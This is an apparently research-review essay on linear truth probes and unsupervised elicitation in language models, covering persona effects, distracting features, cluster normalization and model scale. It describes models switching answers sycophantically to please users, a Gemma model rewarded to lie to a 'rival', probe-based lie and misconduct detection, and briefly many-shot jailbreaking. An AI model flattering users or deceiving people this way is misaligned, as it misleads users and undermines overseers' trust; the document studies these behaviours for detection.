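A model seems to represent truth and a character's approval differently, so a shared representation probably doesn't explain why a truth probe would follow the character. Sturgeon and colleagues' probe for the false beliefs of a past era was 95.2% accurate, and its direction was almost at right angles to the truth direction. The two directions' cosine similarity was −0.003, closer to zero than the 0.023 or so typical of two random directions.

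Cosine similarity can be misleading here, however. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared truth probes trained on different kinds of statement. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity near zero, even when a probe trained on one kind worked almost perfectly on the other. Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 activations at each layer, but in their data nearly all the variation lay along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can agree along those directions and differ everywhere else, where the differences hardly affect their verdicts. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by how much the activations vary:

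$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\;\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the weights of the two probes, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test data. For example, probes with weights (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of 1/10 = 0.1. If the activations have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 0.01 along each of the other two, the weighted similarity is 100/100.09, or more than 0.99, and the two probes would give nearly identical results. In Ying and colleagues' tests, the weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe transferred from one dataset to another, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

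The figure of −0.003 is therefore weak evidence on its own. A more direct check is whether the truth probe separates false claims that Darwin would have believed from false claims he would have rejected. With no persona in place, Llama's probe gave the claims he would have believed an average score of −1.10 and those he would have rejected −0.97, while true claims from the same period averaged +0.41. This supports the conclusion that Llama normally represents truth separately from what a past era believed, though it doesn't show that the two stay separate once Llama is playing the character.

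### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Lampinen and colleagues found that a conversation could reverse the truth direction, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues found that a prompt could make Llama speak as Darwin while the direction hardly moved. The results most likely differ because of how much each context dwelt on the topic being tested. In Gemma, the direction reversed only for questions the conversation had dwelt on, such as those about chakras, and not for general facts. The Darwin prompt describes his era, manner and the limits of his knowledge, but it includes no argument that light travels through an aether. Questions about his beliefs on physics may therefore have been more like the general facts in Gemma than the questions about chakras.

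Earlier work also found that the text before a claim affects truth probes. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten et al., 2024) placed supporting and contradicting sentences before a claim. The probes' outputs changed with those sentences, as they should if the claim depends on them, but often changed with irrelevant sentences too.

The two studies also place the text in different turns. Lampinen and colleagues read the activations at an answer in the model's turn. Sturgeon and colleagues put each claim in the user's turn, and a model playing Darwin doesn't have to treat everything a user says as its own view. But Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results didn't change significantly when they scored the claims with a method that places them in the model's turn, so this difference is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement.

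The length of the conversation may explain more. By the end of the chakra conversation, the transcript contained many such claims, apparently made by Gemma itself. A system prompt states the role only once, so it may be more like the openly fictional stories that had little effect. But open pretence can't be what protects the truth direction, because opposite day was an obvious game and still reversed the simpler probe.

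The choice of probe matters. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tested short prompts such as "You are a staunch flat-earther", followed by either the character's false answer or the ordinary assistant's true one. The prompt was the same for both, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognizing the persona. On Llama 3.3 70B, earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.33 and 0.90. One of them, trained on plain factual sentences, reached only 0.61. It closely resembled Sturgeon and colleagues' probe but was applied at a much earlier layer.

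The study then tested a probe trained partly on questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, such as "always answer with No" when "Yes" was correct. Both answers were still labelled by whether they were factually correct, much as in Lampinen and colleagues' more robust probe. The new probe reached an AUROC of 0.98 on Llama and 0.90 on Gemma 3 27B, the model whose truth direction had reversed in conversation. The two probes differ in other details, but the comparison suggests that a probe trained this way can remain accurate under a one-line persona and still fail after a long conversation.

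In each of the three models, even the better probe scored lowest on a fictional character. On Gemma 3 27B, its AUROC was only 0.69 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books, compared with 0.99 for a conspiracy theorist. The study suggests that models may have difficulty separating facts about our world from facts about invented worlds that many texts describe in consistent detail. If so, the truth direction is most likely to track a character's beliefs when those beliefs form a large, coherent system.

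Lampinen and colleagues compare a false answer with the true answer to the same question, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues mainly measure how far false claims move. A false claim could move only slightly toward "true" and still end up scoring higher than its negation if the negation's score fell at the same time.

A single experiment could test most of these explanations. Researchers could write a long conversation in which Darwin defends the aether and a short prompt that only introduces him. They would apply the same probe to the same model after each one, scoring every claim together with its negation in both the user's turn and the model's. The claims would cover the aether, other Victorian errors that the conversation never mentions, and plain facts. If the probe's scores reversed only for the aether claims, the topic would explain the reversal. If they also reversed for the other Victorian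 errors, the direction would reflect Darwin's whole set of beliefs. Researchers could then train a new probe on several topics after the long conversation to see whether another direction still separated true claims from false ones.

### Broad and narrow truth directions

That last step matters because a probe may fail in a new setting even when the model contains a direction that works there. Ying and colleagues propose that models have many truth directions, some that work across nearly all kinds of statement and others that work for only one. A probe trained on a single kind of statement may pick up a mixture of general and specific directions.

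The researchers collected five kinds of statements, which were true or false by definition, as empirical facts, by logic, within a fictional world, or as ethical judgments. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. They then tested the probes on sycophancy, in which a model changes its answer to please the user. Llama first answered multiple-choice science questions on its own. The researchers then asked each question again, adding a short biography of an expert user and that user's preferred answer. If Llama switched from its original answer to the user's, the new answer counted as a lie. If the user preferred Llama's original answer and Llama kept it, the answer counted as honest. Llama agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't succeed by detecting agreement.

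Ordinary truth probes reached an AUROC of only about 0.55 on these answers, barely better than guessing. Probes trained on sycophantic answers worked almost perfectly on other sycophantic answers, but not on plain facts. So Llama's activations did contain information that distinguished its switched answers from its honest ones, but along a different direction from the one ordinary truth probes use.

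Some of the "lies" may have been honest changes of mind, since it can be reasonable to defer to someone with a doctorate in the subject. Llama switched answers in only 8.5% of cases, and more often when it was less confident in its first answer. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only the questions Llama had first answered confidently, or only those it had first answered correctly. These results make honest deference a less likely explanation for the low score, but don't rule it out.

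A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence that a general truth direction exists. That label is questionable because in one dataset the user tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement breaks the user's instruction and the researchers count it as a lie. To do well on that dataset, the joint probe has to mark false statements as honest. It therefore tracks something closer to whether the model is meeting expectations, which Lampinen and colleagues deliberately trained their probe to ignore. Ying and colleagues summarize a similar result from *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), in which probes followed the instructed answer rather than the facts when a model was told to deceive.

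To separate the broad directions from the narrow ones, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the data, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another on what remained. The first few directions worked across all the datasets. They then removed these, along with others shared by several kinds of statement, and trained probes on one kind at a time. These probes still worked well on their own kind but were close to chance on the rest. Narrow truth directions therefore exist alongside broad ones, and a probe's success on one kind of statement doesn't show whether it has found a broad direction or a narrow one.

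The broad direction may also have little influence on what a model writes. In Llama 3.1 8B, shifting activations along the narrow directions improved the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average, while shifting them along the broad direction worsened the odds by about 7%. These effects are small, and the test used only factual questions, which resemble the training data for many of the narrow directions. Still, by Herrmann and Levinstein's standard, a model must use a belief to work out what to write, and the broad direction hasn't met that requirement.

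Ying and colleagues also compared base models with their post-trained versions. A probe trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and Llama 8B. In the post-trained versions, the AUROC fell to 0.62 for 70B and 0.59 for 8B. They suggest that post-training moves the representation of sycophantic lying away from other forms of falsehood, which may help explain why assistants are more sycophantic than base models. Qwen models showed the same drop only when the researchers penalized large probe weights more heavily, so the size of the drop depends on how the probe is trained. Even 0.74 is weak, so post-training widened a separation between sycophantic lying and other falsehoods that already existed in the base models.

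These probes all used labels, and a label-free method would have less help in finding the truth direction. When Ying and colleagues plotted the main axes of variation in Llama's activations, true and false statements were mixed together, and truth lay along weaker directions. CCS and PCA could still find the truth direction because their contrast pairs remove much of the unrelated variation, but the plot shows how much they depend on that step.

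### Building probes from personas

If training on many kinds of data helps a probe find a broader direction, personas might be an easy way to get that variety. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had Llama 3.2 3B answer the same questions while playing different characters. Eight were deceptive, such as a spin doctor, and seven were honest, such as a whistleblower. They averaged each character's activations into a single point, then used PCA to find the main axes along which the points differed. The first axis cleanly separated deceptive from honest characters, with the default assistant near the honest ones. A similar procedure separated flatterers and yes-men from critics and sceptics.

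They then reduced the activations for each new text to its positions on the first three axes, and trained probes on those three numbers instead of the thousands of original activations. Across five datasets of deception and five of sycophancy, these probes usually transferred better between datasets than ordinary probes did. The largest gains came where ordinary probes had transferred poorly. The three-axis probes lost some accuracy on the dataset they were trained on, as one would expect if the axes leave out details specific to that dataset. Axes built from both groups of characters together also helped probes transfer between deception and sycophancy.

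The evidence comes from two small models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and some of the test sets contain only a few dozen examples. The sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters, and ordinary probes transferred poorly between them, so telling users what they want to hear may not correspond to a single feature.

PCA found the first axis without labels on individual answers, and the axis worked reasonably well as a classifier on several datasets with no further training. But the researchers had chosen characters that differed mainly in honesty, which made it almost certain that honesty would be the most prominent difference between them. If they had chosen astrologers and astronomers, the first axis would probably have separated their two views of the planets, and PCA alone couldn't have identified the correct one.

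## Experiments in which another feature competes with truth

Farquhar and colleagues ran the first direct tests of whether label-free methods find truth when another feature competes with it. They added a feature unrelated to the right answers, then checked whether the methods found that feature or truth.

Their main model was Chinchilla. They repeated the tests on T5-11B, a model from the original CCS study, and on T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions. The tasks were to judge whether a film review was positive, to answer a yes/no question about a passage, and to pick the topic of a short text. Besides CCS and PCA, they used k-means, which sorts the contrast-pair differences into two clusters. They ran each method from 50 random starts. They also trained a probe on correct labels to see how well any probe could do.

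### Random words

In the "Banana" and "Shed" experiment, the label-free methods failed to classify the film reviews because they detected the random word instead. PCA and k-means identified the word with high accuracy, as did many of the 50 CCS probes, some of them perfectly.

PCA and CCS probably pick up the random word because models also represent combinations of features. The word alone should cancel out when PCA subtracts one text in a contrast pair from the other, since both texts end in the same word. Let $s$ be +1 if the text gives the answer "positive" and −1 if it gives "negative", and let $w$ be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". Suppose the model represents the product $sw$ along its own direction. The "positive" and "negative" texts then score +1 and −1 on this direction if the pair ends in "Banana", and −1 and +1 if it ends in "Shed". The two texts in each pair get opposite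 scores, as CCS requires, and the random word determines which text scores +1. Normalization doesn't remove this difference, because $sw$ already averages zero over the "positive" texts.

Truth is also a product of $s$ and something else, because a text is true when its answer matches the sentiment of the review. A method that excluded all such products would also exclude truth.

In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) found that linear probes could read every combination of features he tried from Llama 2 13B with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, though he had set out to show that models don't represent such arbitrary combinations. He gave the model statements about cities and their negations, with "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. One combination was on when exactly one of "starts with Alice" and "contains 'not'"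 held, a feature for which a model has no apparent use. Someone who tried a similar test on another model reported weaker preliminary results, with over 90% accuracy on the single features but at most 75% on the combination.

In the discussion of that post, participants expected most accidental combinations to be much weaker than features that are useful to a model. "Banana" may have been an exception because it was in nearly the best position to be a distraction. Farquhar and colleagues read the activations at the last token, which belonged to the random word itself.

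The random word wasn't always the most prominent feature. When Chinchilla had to choose the topic of a text, the correct choice lay along the main axis of the differences and the random word along the second. PCA and k-means therefore got the topics right, while CCS found the topic from some starting weights and the word from others. The random word affected T5-FLAN-XXL less than the other models, though some of its CCS probes also found the word. On T5-11B, every label-free method was near chance at the topic task, but a probe trained with labels could solve it, so the information was present but not salient enough for the label-free methods to find.

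### Alice's opinion, stated and implied

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that real datasets don't contain "Banana" at random, so they next inserted an opinion. In the prompt, they described Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies, gave her randomly chosen verdict on the review, and asked the model for its own. On Chinchilla, all three label-free methods predicted Alice's verdict accurately and the sentiment of the review poorly. This time CCS gave much the same result from every starting point. They found the same pattern at every layer they tried.

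One mention of her verdict was enough for Chinchilla and T5-11B. T5-FLAN-XXL needed several, and the researchers used five in their main test of it. They suspect that instruction tuning made the model more robust.

The probe may have matched the word in her verdict with the word in the answer instead of tracking her belief. Either way, the method fails because it doesn't return the review's sentiment. But if the probe only matched words, this test is more similar to the "Banana" test than it looks, and it gives little evidence that a character's stance can outcompete truth.

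A third experiment removed the matching words. In the prompt, Alice chose the topics of three short texts and gave the wrong answer whenever the text was about a company. According to the prompt, she dislikes capitalism and avoids saying "company". The prompt then gave a new text and two possible topics, without Alice's answer. Half of the new texts were about companies. Nearly half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer on those texts but did well on all other topics. PCA and k-means stayed accurate throughout, although a plot of the activations also showed a clear split between companies and other topics.

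This comes closer to a stance, but the wording of the texts makes the result ambiguous. Each text ended with a statement like "Alice says 'Choice 1'". If Alice always gets companies wrong, a text in which she picks the wrong topic for a company is a true report of what she says. The probes that seemed to follow Alice may have tracked whether the sentence about her was accurate, which is arguably what a truth probe should do.

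The result also didn't replicate on Mistral-7B. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on that model in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, and none of their CCS probes adopted Alice's answers. PCA got every company text right. The prompt did affect Mistral's own answers, whose accuracy on company texts fell from 96% to 39% once the examples showed Alice avoiding the word. The model's output therefore matched Alice's answers more often than not, even though its strongest direction still followed the correct topic. Laurito and colleagues think the results most likely differ because Chinchilla is ten times larger.

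They had more success reproducing the effect of the stated opinion. On their models other than Mistral, Alice's verdict was often a distraction, though less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. On Mistral, CCS averaged only 56% on the reviews, but few of the probes had picked up the verdict instead, and most had found neither the verdict nor the correct answer.

### The same questions with a different instruction

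The last of these experiments varies the prompt without adding a competing feature. Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla questions from TruthfulQA, each with a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was true. In a second version, they first added instructions to take each question literally, research it carefully and avoid common myths. A third version presented the same text as instructions to a Professor Smith. All the label-free methods did better with the longer prompts, especially PCA and k-means, and the improvement didn't depend on mentioning the professor. The differences between prompts were less systematic on the two T5 models, and T5-11B was mostly at chance with every prompt.

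Laurito and colleagues found TruthfulQA too ambiguous and their results on it too noisy to interpret, so they used CommonClaim, which also contains many common misconceptions. The table gives accuracy on Mistral-7B, including that of the model's own answers.

| Method | Plain prompt | Literal instructions | Professor Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained with labels | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| PCA | 66% | 79% | 79% |
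| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| The model's own answers | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The probe trained with labels did equally well with all three prompts, so truth was about as easy to read from Mistral in each case. The instructions seem to have changed only how strongly truth stood out from other features. They didn't improve Mistral's answers. With the professor prompt, its own accuracy fell by seven points while PCA's rose by thirteen. The prompt that gave the best answers was the worst one for PCA.

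Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method for finding knowledge shouldn't depend on such details, and that nobody has a principled way to choose between prompts when the right answers are unknown. A developer could ask for the truth as clearly as possible, which helped here and also helped CCS and PCA on the quirky models, but later experiments suggest that this often isn't enough.

### Features that were already in the data

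Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on Llama 3.1 8B, a base model. Some read the model's activations, including CCS, PCA and a probe trained on easy labelled examples (statements about which of two numbers is larger). Others used only prompts, including bootstrapping, which stood in for ICM because ICM takes more compute.

The experiments used school maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the task was to say which was better. In one version, the prompt included a statement that a professor had given a particular answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. This cut the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and rewriting one solution in the past or future tense usually changed it by less than 2.

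The three changes are equally consistent and equally irrelevant to which solution is correct, but they differ in how prominent they are in the model. The ranking is what you would expect from a model of human text, where what a professor says usually matters more than the tense. It may even be reasonable to give some weight to a professor's answer, since the model had no information showing that this professor was right only half the time.

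LIAR, a dataset of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, already contains a competing feature, political leaning. Canavan and colleagues used uncorrelated labels for whether each statement is factually correct and whether it leans left or right. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers agreed more with the labels for leaning than with those for correctness, as they should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method's answers still agreed more with the labels for leaning, except those from ensembles of PCA probes, which combine many axes instead of using just the first.

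Truth may have little salience here partly because Llama 3.1 8B lacks the information needed to tell whether many of these statements are true. A claim about a senator's voting record, for example, is easy to place politically but hard to check from memory. This explanation does little to defend the methods, because their output didn't indicate that they were classifying statements by something other than truth.

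The same thing happened with comments from news sites. The researchers used one prompt to ask whether each comment was toxic and another to ask whether it was sexually explicit. With the second prompt, the answers of every method except bootstrapping still matched toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better. Each feature gives the correct answers to a sensible question, but these methods picked up the more prominent feature even though the prompt was clearly about the other.

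The probe trained on number comparisons failed on both datasets too, so the problem isn't confined to methods without labels.

### No model has a single most salient feature

In Chinchilla's activations, the random word was more prominent than the correct choice on film reviews, but less prominent on topics. Mistral's main axis tracked truth much better when the prompt included a few lines of instructions. The most salient feature therefore depends on the dataset and the prompt as well as the model.

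A small change to the earlier toy example illustrates this. Suppose a model represents truth with strength 2 and a user's stated opinion with strength 3, and the two are independent. If every prompt contains an opinion, the variance along the opinion direction is 3² = 9, compared with 2² = 4 for truth, and PCA returns the opinion direction. Now suppose the same model is given prompts of which only a quarter contain an opinion, and the value along the opinion direction is zero in the rest. The variance along that direction falls to 9 × 0.25 = 2.25, and PCA returns the truth direction.

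A participant in the discussion of Marks's post made the same point about language. Whether a text is in English is salient in a mixture of English and Spanish but not in an all-English dataset. Truth likewise becomes less salient when nearly all the answers are the same. If 99 of every 100 command sequences in a dataset are safe, the variance of "this is safe" is only 0.04.

Imbalance in the training data matters for proposed uses such as finding rare cases of AI misconduct. Canavan and colleagues tested its effect with sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The methods also scored low on balanced data, which Canavan and colleagues attributed to salient features other than safety, such as answer length. Imbalance doesn't always lower scores,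 however. On the maths problems, CCS and PCA did at least as well when every training solution was wrong as when half were, which surprised the researchers. Both methods did much worse when every solution was right.

A claim that truth becomes more prominent as models improve should therefore specify the dataset and prompt, because it could hold for plain factual questions but not for political statements or chat logs.

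### Normalizing within clusters

If a known kind of distraction causes the failure, perhaps one can remove it first. Laurito and colleagues average the two activations in each contrast pair and cluster these averages. They then normalize the "Yes" and "No" activations separately within each cluster, instead of across the whole dataset.

The random words show why this can work. The average of a pair still contains "Banana" or "Shed", so the pairs fall into two clusters. Within the "Banana" cluster, every "positive" text scores +1 on the product $sw$ and every "negative" text scores −1. Subtracting each group's average sets these scores to zero, which removes the random word from the differences. Truth remains in the differences because each cluster contains both true and false "positive" texts. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B.

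| Competing feature | CCS | CCS with clusters | PCA | PCA with clusters | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |

The method usually helped on five other models, although it made the probes more sensitive to Alice on Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft. It made no difference on CommonClaim, which had no separate distraction to remove.

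Cluster normalization assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about the right answer, an assumption Laurito and colleagues think needs more study. It can't be strictly true of film reviews, because the review appears in both texts and its sentiment should survive in the average. If the algorithm put positive reviews in one cluster and negative ones in another, normalization would remove truth in the same way as it removes "Banana". This apparently didn't happen in their tests, perhaps because the distractions formed much clearer clusters. It could happen on a dataset where truth is the clearest division, which is where label-free methods otherwise work best.

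Canavan and colleagues tried the method on the maths problems with the professor and found no appreciable improvement for CCS or PCA. This may be because the professor gave a different number for each problem, whereas Alice always used one of two words. Pairs in which the professor favours the first solution may therefore have too little in common to form a cluster. A stance that runs through a whole dataset but isn't marked by a particular word would presumably be at least as hard to isolate.

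### Combining probes and adding easy labels

Researchers combine probes into ensembles in the hope that truth is one of the stronger features even when it isn't the strongest. Canavan and colleagues took the first 128 or 256 axes from PCA and treated each as a probe. One way of combining them without labels is to add the probes one at a time, reverse any probe that disagrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples, and sum their scores.

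The other way uses the labels on the easy number comparisons to weight the probes found with unlabelled data. A probe's weight rises steeply with its AUROC on those comparisons, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 counts about 55 times as much as one at 0.5. This is close to Burns's proposal to list the truth-like features and pick out the right one, except that it combines the probes in a weighted mixture instead of choosing one.

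On LIAR, only ensembles of PCA axes avoided picking up political leaning instead of truth, but they picked up toxicity on the news comments. Bootstrapping avoided toxicity but picked up political leaning. Without labels, a developer wouldn't know which method to trust on a new task. Rescaling the probes so that the strongest axes wouldn't dominate the sum made the ensembles worse on the problems with the professor.

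They also tested a more direct mixture, a single probe trained to minimize the CCS loss on the hard questions and an ordinary supervised loss on the easy ones. The labels on the easy questions were supposed to rule out features other than truth, but the probe still followed political leaning and toxicity.

The easy examples may have been too simple to separate truth from political leaning. A statement that one number is larger than another has no political leaning, so a probe that responds to both leaning and truth can classify it as accurately as one that responds to truth alone. Labels can rule out a competing feature only if that feature and truth disagree somewhere in the labelled data.

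*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with labelled probes. Gemma-2-9B learned through rewards to tell an "ally" the true value of a secret 0 or 1 and a "rival" the opposite. In conversations with allies, the true value and the expected answer are always the same. A probe trained only on those conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006 with rivals, meaning it ranked almost everything backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation, with the true value as the label, scored 1.000. This second probe had about twice as many training examples, and since the prompt stated the secret value, it may only have read a stored copy. Still, Gemma's activations contained the truth throughout, and the first probe's training data included no cases where the truth differed from the expected answer.

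Training on easy labels alone sometimes worked well. On the computer commands, the probe trained on number comparisons reached an AUROC of 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B. It wasn't trained on the unbalanced data, so the shortage of malicious examples couldn't affect it. With the 8B model it reached only 0.67, below the 0.75 that CCS achieved on balanced data.

### How artificial are the rivals?

A fair objection to "Banana" is that anyone can break an unsupervised elicitation method by planting a strong enough distraction. The objection also applies, to some extent, to the experiment in which everyone always copies Alice. It is much weaker for LIAR and the news comments, where the rival features came with the text and the prompt asked for something else. A developer who ran these methods on political claims in good faith could have got the same result.

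The 2026 datasets are still artificial in that factual correctness and political leaning are uncorrelated in LIAR, which makes it easy to see which one a method has followed. In most real data, a competing feature such as expert opinion would usually agree with the truth, so mistakes would be rarer but harder to notice. The tests also leave out methods that retrain the model on the labels they find, as Wen and colleagues did with ICM.

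Farquhar and colleagues worry most about methods that classify claims as true or false according to someone else's beliefs, such as popular opinion. Political leaning and toxicity also don't quite fit this concern, because a method that detects them isn't classifying claims by truth at all. The team did look for a prober case, using claims that implied both a political stance and a mistaken belief, but the resulting probes were mostly inconsistent and inaccurate. TruthfulQA and CommonClaim contain many popular errors, and label-free methods did worst on these datasets with a plain prompt. But accuracy alone doesn't show whether the probes were tracking the misconceptions or were just unreliable. Comparing each wrong verdict with the popular answer to the same question would help settle this.

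## What changes as models get larger

Canavan and colleagues tested competing features only on Llama 3.1 8B, so their results don't show whether a larger model would have followed the truth more often. In the earlier toy model, a label-free method returns whichever of two features is stronger. Truth could therefore become much easier to read as models grow and still not be the feature the method returns. If a larger model represents truth twice as strongly as a smaller one does, and popular belief three times as strongly, truth is easier to read but weaker relative to popular belief. The third quantity in the toy model, how often truth and belief agree, doesn't affect which feature the method returns, but it determines how many answers are wrong when the method returns belief.

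### What "scale" can mean

"Scale" can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training text, the model's general ability or the amount of post-training. Developers usually increase several of these together, so a difference between an old small model and a new large one may have little to do with parameter count.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, looked for a truth direction in 14 small models using 250 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, like "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Vicidomini subtracted the activations for one sentence in each pair from those for the other and took the main axis of the differences, much as PCA does with contrast pairs. Writing such pairs requires knowing the facts, but the calculation uses labels only to decide which end of the axis to call true. For nine of the models, the table gives the AUROC of this axis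 and of a probe trained with labels, and the share of 200 factual prompts that each model completed correctly.

| Model | Facts completed | Main axis | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 28% | 0.705 | 0.762 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 32% | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38% | 0.831 | 0.882 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, code version | 32% | 0.790 | 0.848 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, post-trained | 40% | 0.844 | 0.883 |
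| Llama 3.2 1B | 36% | 0.690 | 0.831 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42% | 0.785 | 0.903 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 36% | 0.777 | 0.875 |
| Gemma 2 2B, post-trained | 34% | 0.876 | 0.883 |

Within Qwen2.5, the axis improved with each increase in size. But doubling Qwen2.5 from 1.5 to 3 billion parameters raised its score by only 0.04, while post-training raised Gemma 2's by about 0.10 with no added parameters. The code version of Qwen2.5 3B did no better than the ordinary 1.5B model. Llama 3.2 1B completed more facts than the larger Qwen2.5 1.5B, yet its axis was less accurate. Vicidomini warns against comparing the share of completed facts across families, because models also differ in how they tend to continue a prompt.

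### Truth becomes easier to find

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, made an early comparison of Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They wrote simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, then plotted the models' activations along their main axes. In the 7B model, the statements about numbers grouped by surface details, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". The 13B model separated true statements from false ones, but "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions. In the 70B model, both kinds separated in the same direction.

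Marks and Tegmark attribute the opposite directions to a feature that correlates with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in the other. For the numbers, "the first number is bigger" would be such a feature, since it holds for true "larger than" statements and false "smaller than" ones. Their own example is close association, which holds for Paris and France whether the sentence reads "Paris is in France" or "Paris is not in France". If statements vary more along such a feature than along truth, the two datasets separate in opposite directions. On this account, truth became more prominent than the shallower feature somewhere between 13 and 70 billion parameters. A similar change occurred across the layers of the 13B model, where statements about cities and their negations separated in opposite directions in early layers and in the same direction in later ones.

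CCS also worked better in larger models. In the 13B and 70B models, every type of probe that Marks and Tegmark trained on the number statements, including CCS, was more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations. They also shifted activations toward "true" while a model judged a false translation, and measured how far its answer moved. A score of 100% would mean the model accepted the false translation as confidently as a correct one. With the CCS direction from statements about cities, the score was 31% in the 13B model and 55% in the 70B model. A direction computed from labelled statements, running from the average false statement about cities to the average true one, scored 85% and 81%. So the smaller model already had a direction that strongly affected its answers, but CCS was worse at finding it.

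Marks and Tegmark deliberately limited how much their statements varied in ways other than truth, so few other features could be as prominent. They acknowledge that their datasets can't distinguish truth from what people commonly believe. They did rule out the possibility that the probes only detected probable text. For negated translations, the 70B model tended to assign higher probability to false statements than to true ones, and probes trained to detect probable text did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones on datasets like this.

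Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested which models have a truth direction that also holds for negated statements. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes worked on the negations for none of the topics in Llama 2 7B, four in Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, five in Llama 3.1 70B, and all six in the post-trained version of the 70B model. They conclude that consistent truth directions appear only in capable models. They also argue that Herrmann and Levinstein's probes failed on negated sentences because of the model, not the probing method.

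Only some of these steps mainly add parameters, such as going from 7B to 13B within Llama 2 or from 8B to 70B within Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 8B matched the larger Llama 2 13B because it belongs to a newer generation, and the sixth topic came from post-training. Bao and colleagues also set a low threshold, counting any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level, as a success.

Vicidomini's results suggest why small models fail this test. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, an axis based on plain statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other plain statements but 0.079 on negated ones, which means it nearly always ranked false negated statements above true ones. When the data included both kinds, the main axis almost coincided with what Vicidomini calls the polarity direction (cosine similarity 0.96). This direction is the difference between true and false plain statements minus the same difference for negated ones. Both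 "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" score high on it, so it is much the same as Marks and Tegmark's close association, which was more salient than truth in this small model.

Together, the three studies suggest that truth becomes more prominent relative to association as models become more capable. But a method that checks consistency was already unlikely to select association, because association gives a claim and its negation the same score. Popular belief gives them opposite scores, as truth does, and truth could become more prominent relative to association without becoming more prominent relative to popular belief.

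The improvement along the main axis may also be due less to truth becoming more prominent than to larger models knowing more. From the smallest to the largest of the three base Qwen2.5 models, the main axis improved from 0.705 to 0.831, but the labelled probe improved almost as much. The gap between them changed little, going from 0.057 to 0.062 and then to 0.051. Vicidomini reports that this gap narrows within a family as models complete more facts, but it widened between the two smallest Qwen models.

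Results for ICM also improve with size. Wen and colleagues found that on TruthfulQA, Llama 8B did moderately worse when it learned from ICM's labels than from correct labels, while Llama 70B did about equally well with either. For reward models trained on ICM's labels for 5,000 pairs of replies, average accuracy on a standard benchmark rose from 69% with Claude 3.5 Haiku to 79% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Reward models trained on production-grade human labels improved even more. They were slightly less accurate than the ICM-trained ones with Haiku but more accurate with Sonnet, partly because they did much better on two difficult sets of questions. The two Claude models belong to different generations, so this comparison doesn't isolate size either.

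### Larger models also follow a role more closely

Some features that compete with truth for prominence also get stronger in larger models. Lampinen and colleagues repeated their two long conversations, about consciousness and chakras, on three sizes of Gemma 3. On questions about the conversation's topic, the truth direction reversed in the 27B model and, less strongly, in the 12B model. In the 4B model, scores for these questions hardly changed. They can't say whether size itself explains the difference, because the 4B model is also worse at using a long context.

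A small model might also look stable because it had no clear verdict to reverse. Qwen3 14B answered only 52% of the questions about consciousness correctly before any conversation. With no clear baseline to measure a change against, the team tested that model only on opposite day.

They connect the trend in Gemma to a broader finding that larger models adapt more readily to their context. Larger models learn new tasks better from examples in a prompt, and are also more vulnerable to many-shot jailbreaking, in which a long prompt full of harmful answers leads a model to give another. Taking on a role over a long conversation may draw on the same ability. If so, training a model to use context better would also strengthen the stance that fits the context.

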